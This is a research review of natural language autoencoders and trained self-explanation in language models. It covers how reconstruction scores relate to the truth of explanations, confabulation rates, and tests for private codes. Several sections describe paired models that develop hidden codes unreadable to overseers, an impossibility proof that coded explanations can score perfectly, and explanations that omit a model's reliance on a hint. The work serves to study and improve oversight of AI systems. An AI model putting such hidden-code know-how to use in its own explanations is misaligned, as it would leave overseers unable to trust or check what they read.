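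An independent reconstructor takes "market" to mean a market and rebuilds the wrong scene, so its score is lower from the start. Replacing "market" with "harbour" makes the score no worse on average, because the reconstructor already had the wrong place. If the explanation had correctly said "forest", the same replacement would have lowered the score. This is why coded words lose most of their influence in Dingeto's swap while true words keep theirs.

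| What the explanation contains | Paraphrase, with the trained reconstructor | Original text, with an independent reconstructor |
|---|---|---|
| "Forest" for a forest | Score changes little | Score changes little |
| An invented detail that the reconstruction doesn't use | Score changes little | Score changes little |
| A signal in the choice between synonyms | Score falls | Score falls |
| "Market" for a forest | Score changes little | Score falls |

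The translation agents that used "punk" for "child" had a code like "market". Paraphrasing their messages might have changed "punk" to "rocker" or "rebel", and the German agent could well have kept writing about children. The paraphrase test changes the text but keeps the reader that trained alongside the verbalizer. Šekrst and Geld ask for a check that the verbalizer's training could never have adapted to, which the paraphrase test does not provide here.

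The swap can still miss a code built on an odd association that both reconstructors had before training, which is a risk when they start from the same language model.

### Why the two results differ

The results of Anthropic's test and Dingeto's swap are compatible, since an NLA whose explanations are full of words like "market" could pass the first and fail the second. Neither study ran both on the same NLA. Dingeto rewrote the explanations of the released Qwen NLA and used the swap only on the artificial stories.

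Large NLAs still seem unlikely to use codes as heavily as the small ones did, because an outside model could interpret their explanations. Lek and colleagues gave explanations from Anthropic's four released NLAs to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from a different developer, without the source text. It picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time and correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about things like topic, tense and language. If the explanations regularly used "market" to mean "forest", DeepSeek should have done much worse.

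As training continued, the explanations became more useful to outside readers as well as to the trained partner, which is what the simplest-route argument predicts. In their own training runs, Lek and colleagues compared each explanation with one for a closely related text that had a different answer to a question such as who lent whom a book. After the warm start, the judge gave the right answer roughly two to three times as much probability with the matching explanation as with the other one. Within a few hundred updates, that ratio had risen to between about three and eleven.

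These questions don't cover every detail, so a verbalizer could still describe the topic accurately while using invented names and numbers as a code. Dingeto's audit of the Qwen NLA suggests that this is uncommon, because the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. A detail can't carry a code if changing it doesn't affect the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, but the result is still very different from the coded slots in the stories.

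The lack of a warm start doesn't explain the difference, because Dingeto's verbalizer had one. What the verbalizer learned during the warm start may have mattered more. The correct descriptions filled all five slots, so it learned to name an activity and an ending even though it couldn't read either from the activation. With eight possible words for each, those two slots have 64 combinations and can carry 6 bits. The name, place and object together have 20 × 12 × 12 = 2,880 combinations, or about 11.5 bits. The template therefore gave the verbalizer and reconstructor a spare channel that could carry more than half as much information as the three real facts. A verbalizer that writes free text is under less pressure to fill such gaps, although it often invents details anyway.

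Dingeto also doesn't mention a KL penalty when describing the training. A penalty would have discouraged the verbalizer from writing "market" where the warm start had firmly taught it to write "forest", but not where it was unsure, as it probably was in several of Dingeto's slots. When an activation contained only part of the information about a slot, the verbalizer filled the slot correctly 15% to 26% of the time. Its accuracy was this low in some marketplace slots even though a probe could recover the right word 55% to 72% of the time.

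Size may matter too, but the relationship between the models seems more important. In an ordinary NLA, both halves are copies of the model they describe, so they already have some connection between its activations and words. Dingeto's verbalizer was a different model that read a tiny network's activations through a learned adapter, and only the warm start connected the activation for a forest with the word "forest". The argument that truth is easiest to learn depends on such connections already existing, so the artificial stories are an unfavourable test of it.

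In another experiment, Dingeto studied Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Only 6% of the words that the verbalizer listed as being in the passage were actually there, but the reconstruction depended on 48% of the listed words. At least 42% were therefore wrong but still affected the reconstruction, so the pattern isn't confined to templates. But the verbalizer was again a different model from the one under study, the reconstructions were poor, and Dingeto measured the words' influence only with the trained reconstructor. Some of the wrong words may have been close enough to the right ones that any reader could have used them.

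An NLA whose halves are copies of a larger model can also reconstruct well with false wording. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), a Qwen2.5-7B NLA that was warm-started on deliberately false statements reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the normal 0.70, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Its explanations often got the last word of the passage right, which may account for much of that score, so the result doesn't prove that the NLA used a code. But it shows that reconstruction training doesn't necessarily replace false wording with true wording.

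The evidence therefore favours the simplest-route argument on messages in the wording, and mostly favours it on the broad content of large NLAs. For false but meaningful details, the critics have clear evidence from small models, but there is no comparable test of a large one. A rough version would take little extra work, because training an NLA already produces a reconstructor trained on the warm-start summaries but on none of the verbalizer's later text. Researchers could save that copy and give it explanations from the end of training. Its score would fall partly because the style had changed, so they would have to compare how true and false claims affected its output, as Dingeto did. If true claims still affected its output but false ones on which the trained reconstructor relied did not, the pair would have developed a code during reinforcement learning.

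## Whether the claims become truer as reconstruction improves

An explanation without hidden codes can still contain many false statements, though there was some reason to expect training to remove these statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the claims in each explanation that it could check against the document. They then deleted the claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. If true claims contribute more to the reward, a verbalizer should presumably write more of them as it trains for longer.

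That didn't happen. The NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and this rate stayed roughly flat throughout training.

The same deletion test suggests why. Deleting a false claim hurt the reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text. For instance, one explanation included the false claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals, but the claim still pointed to the right country and subject. Training therefore rewards removing false claims that are completely off the subject much more than removing ones that are nearly right.

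The reconstructor also adapts to the verbalizer's mistakes. Because it learns by minimising squared error, its best output for a given text is roughly the average of all the activations that lead the verbalizer to write that text. If the verbalizer writes the name of one Joseon king for passages about a dozen different ones, the reconstructor will learn to treat the name as "some Joseon king", and getting the name wrong will barely increase the error. "A Joseon king" would be true and might score just as well, but training changes the wording only if the new wording scores better.

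Both trends in the deletion test were noisy. They held across many explanations but often failed within a single one, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any particular claim.

### Themes, names and details

More specific claims are true less often. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the passage supported about 64% of claims about its theme, such as that it concerns the records of the Joseon dynasty. It supported 28% of claims that named a person or other entity, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations.

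Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred across explanations of nearby tokens. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim made at the final token. They therefore advise reading explanations for recurring themes and distrusting single facts.

They also compared the explanations with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate tool that breaks an activation down into a small number of recognisable features. The two generally agreed well. But the features tend to represent broad concepts, while the claims are often more specific, so this agreement mostly supports the explanations' themes, which were already more reliable than the details.

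### Planting Carthage and planting falsehoods

The verbalizer learns what an explanation looks like from summaries written by Claude, so its false claims might come from those summaries or from the reinforcement learning that follows. To separate these two possible sources, the outside team that planted the sentence about Carthage used Anthropic's published code to train several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the summaries.

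Reinforcement learning soon removed that sentence, so the team made the bias harder to remove by asking Claude to work a love of Carthage into everything it wrote. One summary compared the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, 9% of the verbalizer's explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6% did. At the end, 2 explanations in 1,000 mentioned it, without any affection (one referred to Carthage College). The team attributes the decline to the verbalizer's limit of 150 tokens, since metaphors about Carthage use up tokens that could carry information useful to the reconstructor.

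Training removes material that doesn't vary with the activation, or that says at length what the verbalizer could say briefly. It may not remove a false claim that does vary with the activation. The team tested this by asking Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false. In its summary of an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages and that the advertisement listed silk, glue, scissors and plastic as required materials.

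To track the results, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations for 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim against its text. A true claim scored 1, a false or nonsensical one scored 0, and a partly true one scored in between. Claude skipped claims it could not decide.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
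| FVE of the whole NLA, after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true of the text, before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true of the text, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the false-start run's disadvantage in reconstruction, but it barely improved the accuracy of that run's explanations. In the normal run, it made the explanations considerably less accurate. The two NLAs ended with nearly equal reconstruction scores but an elevenfold difference in accuracy, so the accuracy of the explanations depended much more on the verbalizer's starting point than on the quality of reconstruction.

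Both NLAs explained a passage about strength training that broke off in the middle of the word "exercise". Both explanations were about exercise and correctly gave the last fragment as "exer". The normal NLA described the passage as marketing for rehabilitation, which is partly right, while the false-start NLA wrongly described it as being about a book. Nearly all the other details in both explanations were invented.

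One of the team's two explanations for how such text can reconstruct an activation is that a few true words supply most of the information needed. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and the verbalizer learned to do the same. An explanation typically has three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token. Earlier work found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two hardly affects it. When the team trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations.

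The other possibility is that Claude's false claims vary with the text in a consistent way, so the reconstructor could learn which inventions go with which texts. The team compares this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up its teacher's favourite animal from the teacher's choice of numbers. The experiment with the last paragraph clearly supports the first explanation, but the second is still a guess. Both could be true. Even in the false-start run, the themes were often roughly right, which would help the reconstructor under either explanation.

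These results come from one small and rather old model, and the team trained on 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA makes true claims far more often, even about details, although its FVE is lower, at 0.61. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how inaccurate a large model's explanations will be, but stronger evidence that we can't infer accuracy from a high FVE.

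### More useful and less accurate

Lek and colleagues tracked both properties during training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. Another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote the warm-start summaries, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged the explanations every 100 updates, up to update 1,600. The researchers use "assertion risk" to mean the share of claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support.

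The explanations did become more useful to a judge answering questions about closely related texts. Without an explanation, the judge gave the right answer a probability of 0.5. With one, the typical probability was 0.60 to 0.67 after the warm start, depending on the model, and rose to between 0.68 and 0.82 later in training.

Confabulation increased at the same time. Lek and colleagues combine it with bad writing in an index,

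*I*(*t*) = ½ [*R*(*t*)/*R*(0) + *D*(*t*)/*D*(0)]

where *R* is the assertion risk, *D* is the number of writing defects per explanation, and *t* counts training updates, so the index starts at 1. Its correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because half of the index doesn't measure truth, and any two quantities that both rise during training will be highly correlated whether or not one causes the other. The change in the claims themselves is more informative. In the second half of training, the assertion risk and the share of the text taken up by such claims were up to 11 percentage points higher than after the warm start.

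Assertion risk was high in every NLA. In the four that Anthropic released for open models, it was 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B and 93% for Qwen2.5-7B. Unsupported or contradicted claims made up more than half of the text in all four. Lek and colleagues' own NLAs did slightly better, at 78% to 84%.

A reader can learn more from less accurate text because a claim can be false as a whole and still contain the part that answers the question, as in the explanation of Jonn Hart's stage name. A judge that has to answer a question can use that part, but judges that score claims as supported or unsupported give no credit for it.

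### Why the trend was flat in one study and worse in others

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, while the other two studies found that it rose in NLAs with a normal warm start. In one of those two, true claims fell from 21% to 7.6%, so the share of claims that failed rose from 79% to about 92%. That increase of about 13 points is close to the largest that Lek and colleagues found.

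The models are the most obvious difference. Anthropic measured the flat rate on its own Claude models, while the rises come from open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. A more capable verbalizer may guess less often or more accurately. The larger released NLAs also had a lower assertion risk than the smaller ones, which fits this explanation, although the four models differ in other ways.

The training also differed. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for the Claude NLAs, while a much smaller model wrote them for Lek and colleagues. The Carthage team asked for two or three features per summary, while Anthropic had asked for four or five. It also limited explanations to 150 tokens, while Anthropic's could run to nearly 500. In a shorter explanation, the final token and its surroundings take up a larger share of the text, leaving less room for broad statements about the theme, which are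 the most likely to be true.

The judges also counted claims differently. Haiku 4.5 scored only claims it considered verifiable. Opus 4.8 gave partial credit and skipped claims it couldn't decide. DeepSeek counted a claim as a failure even when the source just didn't mention it, but excluded predictions about how the text would continue. An invented but harmless detail could therefore count as a failure for one judge and be left out of the total for another. So the levels in the three studies aren't comparable, though a trend within a run can still be detected if the judge stays the same throughout.

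A trend in the share of supported claims could also come from a change in the mix of claims alone. With Opus 4.6's figures, an explanation that is half themes and half details would have 44% of its claims supported. If details grew to 70% of the claims, that share would fall to 36%, even if the verbalizer had become no worse at themes or details. Such a shift is plausible because reconstruction rewards specific information. Measuring themes and details separately at each stage of training would show whether it occurs.

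No NLA with a normal warm start made truer claims as its reconstruction improved in any of the three studies. The false-start NLA did, but fewer than 1% of its claims were true even at the end. These results are evidence against the strongest form of the argument that truth is the easiest thing to learn. They are consistent with a weaker form, in which training makes the text more informative about its subject but doesn't prevent the verbalizer from producing false details.

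### How much of the explanation the reconstruction uses

If the reconstruction hardly depends on an explanation's specific claims, the reward can't do much to correct them. Dingeto tested this on the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA by taking 1,517 specific claims from its explanations, changing each one to a false alternative, and measuring how far the reconstruction score fell. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if the score fell by more than 0.05, and 2.1% of the claims met that threshold. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

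Small editing mistakes can badly distort this test. Dingeto first used a judge model that often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim. Only 68% of its edits were valid, and the extra changes made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The reported figures come from a different judge model, which made valid edits 99% of the time.

The 2% is still a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control, Dingeto added topics to the explanations and checked whether the score picked out one that the activation was known to encode. It did so only 28% of the time. If the main test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7% or 8%, but the tests differ enough that this is only a rough estimate. Dingeto puts more weight on a comparison between the general subject of a text and its specific facts. When simple probes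 read the activation directly, they recovered the subject about three times as well as the facts (18% against 6%, after correcting for chance).

So most of the facts that the NLA fails to report don't seem to be in the activation, at least in a form that a probe can find. Reading a later layer would help only a little. Dingeto took 316 false claims and checked, at each layer, whether the correct word was among the 50 that the model's output stage ranked highest. It was there 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA reads and 10% of the time at the last layer.

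This suggests a simple explanation for much of the confabulation. The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write summaries full of names and quotations, as if it had read the passage. The activation supplies only the subject and the last few words, so the verbalizer has to guess the rest. It isn't rewarded for writing that it doesn't know a name, and a guess may convey a little more about the subject.

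Sampling more explanations doesn't solve the problem either. In Dingeto's random sample, 75% of claims were false, and 69% were still false when a judge with access to the truth picked the best of five explanations. Reinforcement learning reinforces the better attempts in a group, so even a reward for truth would have few truthful attempts to reinforce at first.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

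These rates all concern claims about the input text, but an explanation of a model is interesting mainly for its claims about the model. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction cannot test those claims even in principle, because a sentence can identify the right activation while describing it wrongly. They distinguish clauses that identify a state from clauses that characterise it by describing what it does.

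Suppose a model is answering a chemistry question, and a note in the prompt says that the answer is B. In this imaginary example, the activation has only three numbers. The first represents chemistry, the second represents the note, and the third is positive if the model is relying on the note and negative if it is disregarding it. The activation is (0.70, 0.70, 0.14), so the model is relying on the note. Suppose also that guessing the average activation would give a squared error of 0.5.

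| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemistry question with a note saying B, which the model is relying on | (0.70, 0.70, 0.14) | 0 | 1.00 |
| A chemistry question with a note saying B | (0.70, 0.70, 0) | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| A chemistry question with a note saying B, which the model is disregarding | (0.70, 0.70, −0.14) | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Some science question with a note saying B, which the model is relying on | (0.35, 0.70, 0.14) | 0.12 | 0.76 |

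The third description gets the model's behaviour backwards, but it scores higher than the fourth, which gets the behaviour right and is only vague about the subject. The score depends on how much each phrase changes the reconstruction, and the phrase about the model's reliance on the note, which matters most to us, changes it least. If the activation did not encode that reliance at all, the first and third descriptions could score the same.

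The completely true description still earns the highest reward in this example, and with enough training the verbalizer might find it. But the reconstructor would first have to learn how the words "relying on" should change the third number, and the resulting small gain in reward would have to stand out from everything else that varies between attempts. In a real activation with thousands of numbers, a few more words about the subject or the last token would often raise the reward more.

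Šekrst and Geld read Anthropic's deletion test in the same way. They argue that if the score measured truth, false claims should do equally badly whether or not they relate to the text. In the test, claims instead ranked by how close they were to the text, and true claims did best because they are usually the closest. This seems right as a description of the score, but closeness and truth are not independent, and for themes, closeness is a fairly good guide to truth.

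They also propose that users treat the measured rate of false claims as a lower bound on the rate among claims that nobody can check. This is a sensible precaution rather than a measurement, since the verbalizer could in principle be more accurate about the model's processing than about names in the text.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns the argument into a short proof. Take any NLA and a rule that swaps texts one for one, such as exchanging "Texas" and "Ohio" wherever they occur. Call the rule *σ* and its reverse *σ*⁻¹. Now apply *σ* to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor apply *σ*⁻¹ before it reads. With *V* for the verbalizer and *R* for the reconstructor, the new round trip is

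(*R* ∘ *σ*⁻¹) ∘ (*σ* ∘ *V*) = *R* ∘ *V*

where ∘ means "applied after". Every reconstruction is the same as before, so every score based on reconstruction is too, but a person who reads the new explanations will believe that the model is thinking about Ohio. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof doesn't show that training produces such NLAs, and the warm start makes this particular swap very unlikely. Denamganaï notes that among the NLAs people really train, better reconstruction could still go along with more reliable reading.

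Denamganaï measured what a reader learns in practice using line-ups built from real chatbot conversations, 96 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. Each line-up contains one short true account of the conversation and eight false ones. A judge ranks them using the NLA's explanation, and its score is the share of false accounts ranked below the true one. The judge can sometimes identify the true account from its wording alone, so Denamganaï also measures the score with an explanation from a different conversation. The reported gain is the improvement from using the right explanation, as a percentage of the gap between the mismatched score and a perfect score of 1. If the mismatched score were 0.60, for example, a gain of 12% would raise it to about 0.65.

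Readers of the Qwen explanations gained 58% to 74% when the false accounts described other conversations. When the false accounts were edited versions of the true one, with a word like "trademark" changed to "copyright", a language model reading the explanations gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge gained 92% to 100% from the conversation itself. The explanations were therefore good for identifying which conversation an activation came from, but poor for deciding between two similar statements about it. Replacing Qwen's reconstructor with one from the Gemma NLA did not make its explanations less useful for this task, so a private code is unlikely to explain Qwen's small gain. Gemma's explanations did become somewhat less useful in the reverse swap.

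These line-ups still test facts about the text. Denamganaï also ran one test of the model's processing, checking whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could recover this information from the activations of both models, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. Judges that read the explanations could recover little about the hint's effect once Denamganaï stopped them from using their own knowledge of the answers.

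Bazzani and Mossing suggested that a similar failure occurred because activations may contain little information of this kind. That may be true of the model they studied, but in Denamganaï's two models the information was present and the text did not include it. Training a verbalizer only on reconstruction would do little to make it include this information if, like the third number in the example, the information makes up only a small part of the activation.

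## Training explanations against measured facts about the model

In Denamganaï's experiment, the activations showed whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned this. A more direct approach is to measure such a fact first, for instance by running the model with and without the hint, and then train a model to state it. The measurement can serve as a target for supervised fine-tuning or as the basis for a reward. Training then doesn't reinforce a convenient explanation that contradicts the measurement. However, it covers only the facts that somebody thought to measure.

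### Features, patches and hints

Li and colleagues trained explanations against three kinds of fact. One is what a feature responds to, where a feature is a direction in the activations that a sparse autoencoder finds. The public database Neuronpedia holds automatically written descriptions of many features. The explainer receives a feature's direction in place of a word, much as an NLA's verbalizer receives an activation, and learns to write the feature's description.

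The next kind of fact is the effect of changing an activation. The target model reads "Paris is the capital of" with a list of possible answers. The researchers then run it again using activation patching, which replaces the activations at one token, across a block of neighbouring layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether the answer changes and what it becomes, for example "Italy". Patching often has no effect, so the researchers sampled the data to get roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers.

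The remaining kind of fact is how part of the input influences the model's output, such as how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a line like "Hint: A" were removed.

| What the explainer has to state | Model explains itself | Another model explains it | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature responds to | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| The effect of patching an activation | 64 | 54 | 5 |
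| The effect of removing a hint | 83 | 58 | 9 |

For features, the target was Llama-3.1-8B, the other explainer was Qwen3-8B, and the figures are a judge model's ratings out of 100. For patching and hints, the two models swapped roles, and the figures are percentages of answers that were exactly right. Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer on only 8.6% of questions, but removing it changed the answer on roughly half. Qwen predicted by default that hints didn't matter, though as far as anyone knows it had learned nothing false about hints in particular.

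The feature scores probably understate how good the descriptions are, because many of the labels are poor. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest mark. They attributed more than 40 of these marks to bad labels and only about 27 to an unexplained error by the explainer. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its official label was about technical terms in computing. The explainer, which had trained on thousands of such labels, correctly described the feature as marking comparisons or contrasts.

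### Whether a model explains itself best

The hypothesis behind this work is that a model has privileged access to itself: it can learn to explain its own computation more accurately than another model can. The table supports this, and the result also holds with the roles reversed. When Llama was the target, it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint 64% of the time, compared with 57% for Qwen.

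Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the target, described the target's features just as well as the target did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse, and considerably worse when it had to learn from scratch how to translate the smaller model's activations into its own. Explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions scored 57 and Gemma itself scored 43. Part of the advantage of self-explanation for features therefore comes from sharing a representation, which saves the explainer from having to learn a translation. This also reduces the training data that self-explanation needs. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

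When Li and colleagues removed the substituted activation from Qwen's prompt, its accuracy on the patching task fell only from 64% to 60%, which was still higher than Llama's accuracy with the activation. Most of Qwen's advantage therefore can't come from reading the activation. It could come from processing the same sentence itself, because its confidence in the answer would indicate something about how easily a patch could change that answer.

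Other experiments suggest that the ability to describe activations is largely present before a model is trained to do so. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) froze the language model and trained only a small adapter. The adapter multiplies an activation by one number and adds a fixed vector before inserting it into a prompt that asks for its meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter has 4,097 trained numbers, compared with about eight billion in the model. On activations from prompts about Wikipedia topics, the descriptions identified the right topic 79% of the time, up from 1% without training.

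The added vector produced about 85% of the improvement that Pepper and colleagues' best adapter made in predicting held-out labels. The vector is the same for every activation, so it carries no information about any particular one. Some of its effect may come from making the model write in the style of the labels, but the topic test suggests that it also gets the model to treat the inserted activation as something to describe. An adapter with 16.8 million parameters overfitted badly when trained on sparse-autoencoder features.

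The adapters' descriptions of features could also be better than the labels used to train them. In one test, a model writes text to match a description, and the researchers check whether the feature becomes active. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, 70% of the adapter's attempts succeeded, against 50% for the original labels, but the adapter had six attempts at each description. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank from 8 points to 3 when each label also got five paraphrases. On a test of recognising text that activates a feature, the best adapter only tied with the labels. Even matching imperfect labels is a good result, because it suggests that the adapter learns what the labels have in common without learning many of their individual mistakes.

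Models show some evidence of privileged access even without explanation training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked large models questions such as what the fifth word of their reply would be, and found that models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. They also trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with arbitrary words. It then became better at predicting its first word, although the training never included questions about it.

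### Explaining a model that has changed

Li and colleagues train only a copy to explain the original model, so their labels stay correct for the original. A model that explains itself in ordinary use would have to be trained directly, and the training could also change its other answers. If it did, labels measured before training would no longer be correct, and a model that learned them perfectly would describe itself as it was before training.

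Guo and colleagues examined whether this happens. They first recorded how Qwen3-8B behaved on three tasks, with and without a cue in the prompt. One was the hint task. In another, the model judged whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, and the cue was an instruction presenting the story as somebody else's. In the third, the model decided whether to refuse a request, and the cue described the user, for example as a certified sex-education teacher. The researchers then turned each pair of results into a fixed explanation, such as "the answer would change to B".

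They then trained the model on those explanations while penalising changes in its behaviour. The training minimises

*L* = E[−log *p*(*e* | *q*)] + *λ* E[KL(*p*₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*))]

In the first term, *q* is a question about the effect of removing the cue, *e* is the recorded explanation, and *p* is the probability that the current model gives it. In the second, *x* is an ordinary prompt, *y* is an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability that the model gave that answer before training. The KL divergence measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from their old values, and is zero if they haven't changed. If the old model gave A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, and the new model gives each with 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The weight *λ* was 1 in the main experiments.

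This KL penalty keeps the behaviour being explained close to what it was and leaves the explanations free to change, whereas the one in NLA training keeps the explanations close to their starting style.

The penalty reduced the drift in behaviour but did not eliminate it, and the cases where behaviour still drifted were useful tests. Suppose the old model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the recorded explanation was that removing the hint changes the answer to B. If the trained model now answers B either way, the correct explanation of its current behaviour is that removing the hint would not change the answer. All of its training labels described the old model, so one might expect it to give the old explanation.

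On new questions where the trained model's current behaviour differed from its original behaviour, its explanations matched the current behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on the Reddit posts and 63% on refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, though they don't claim that the model is aware of anything. Overall, its explanations on the hint task matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time. The effect also appeared on the hint task in four other models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

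Without the penalty, the effect reversed, and the explanations matched the old model better than the new one. The model's behaviour on the hint task changed a lot within the first thousand steps, almost entirely in its answers when the hint was present. This is troubling in practice because the explanations would be consistent and well supported by the original measurements, but would describe the old model instead of the current one.

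Guo and colleagues tested whether the coupling arose because the trained model's behaviour had become simpler and so easier to describe. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain the trained model, using labels measured from that model. The copy was right 78.5% of the time. The trained model explained its own current behaviour more accurately than the copy did, although it had never seen a label describing that behaviour.

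### Shared machinery

A possible explanation for this result is that the model has no record of how its earlier version would have answered a new question, and the easiest way to work this out is to use the computation that produces its current answers. Guo and colleagues similarly propose that the computation that reports behaviour comes to reuse the computation that produces it.

They tested this by patching activations between two hint questions. The hint was the same in both, but the model's answers differed, and so did the correct explanations. For each layer and token, they measured how far the patch moved the answer and how far the same patch moved the explanation, using

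(*ℓ*(patched) − *ℓ*(before)) / (*ℓ*(source) − *ℓ*(before))

where *ℓ* is the model's raw score for the relevant output. The result is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces the output of the prompt that the activation came from.

In the model trained with the penalty, patches that had a large effect on the answer also had a large effect on the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. The original model's low correlation is weak evidence because that model could barely do the explanation task, with 14% to 18% of its explanations correct. The comparison with the unpenalised model is better evidence, since that model had learned to explain but its explanations didn't follow its behaviour.

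The evidence for shared machinery is good for the answer the model gives with the hint, but rather incomplete for the answer it would have given without the hint, which is the one the explanation has to report. Patches moved this second answer and the explanation together only when the activation came from a question where removing the hint changed the answer and went into one where it didn't. There was no such link in the opposite direction. The effects were also about half as large. This test is noisier because the patched tokens don't line up between the prompts, but Guo and colleagues say they can't explain the asymmetry.

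### When explanations follow behaviour

Guo and colleagues' main hypothesis is that coupling requires the labels to agree with the model's *current* behaviour often enough throughout training. Their results from varying the penalty fit this. The effect appeared once *λ* reached about 0.005, which is also when the model's behaviour began to drift less.

That experiment can't distinguish staying close to the labels from staying close to the original model, because the labels came from the original model. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, rewriting the labels at every training step so that a chosen share were correct for the current model and the rest were randomly wrong. Explanations followed the model's current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels were correct, but their accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. The model's similarity to its original self stayed roughly constant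 across these runs, so it can't explain the difference in accuracy.

They also replaced Qwen's labels with labels measured from Llama-3.1-8B. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of the questions, so barely half of Llama's labels were right about the original Qwen. Even when all the labels came from Llama, Qwen's explanations matched its own current behaviour better than they matched Llama's, although their accuracy about Qwen fell from 88% to 69%.

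This is hard to reconcile with the 70% threshold. A likely reason is that the experiment with random errors used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times higher than the other experiments. At the usual rate, wrong labels had done too little damage to show a threshold. The 70% figure is therefore best understood as specific to that set-up.

Varying the learning rate also produced the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. At high rates, the model drifts far from its original behaviour, so the fixed labels agree with it less and less. If coupling depended on this agreement, it should weaken. Instead, the explanations became less accurate about both the current and the original behaviour, but their advantage in describing the current one grew. At the lowest rate there was no advantage. Guo and colleagues report this as an open problem and suggest that large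 adjustments may lead the model to produce explanations using the mechanisms that already produce its answers.

How much training can change the model seems to matter too. Instead of adjusting all the weights, researchers often train small add-on matrices, whose capacity depends on their rank. With ranks up to 80, behaviour still drifted but the explanations didn't follow it. They began to follow it at rank 96, and the effect grew up to rank 256, the highest tried. Agreement between labels and behaviour can't fully explain this result either.

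### Behaviour that the labels never covered

Coupling between a model's explanations and its computation would be most useful if it extended to behaviour the model learns from other training. Guo and colleagues tested this with nonsense questions, such as one about the "Lomar schema" for classifying imaginary crystals. They trained the model on arbitrary answers to these questions, alongside the usual explanation training on real questions. The training included no explanations of the model's behaviour on the nonsense questions, but the model explained that behaviour correctly 90.5% of the time.

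The model was right 79.8% of the time on nonsense questions it had never seen. It nearly always followed the hint on these questions, so that part was easy to predict. Naming the letter it would have chosen without the hint was harder. Those choices were spread almost evenly over the four letters, so neither knowledge of the subject nor a simple rule about hints could predict them. It can be hard to rule out every shortcut, but the natural explanation is that the model did something very like working out its own answer.

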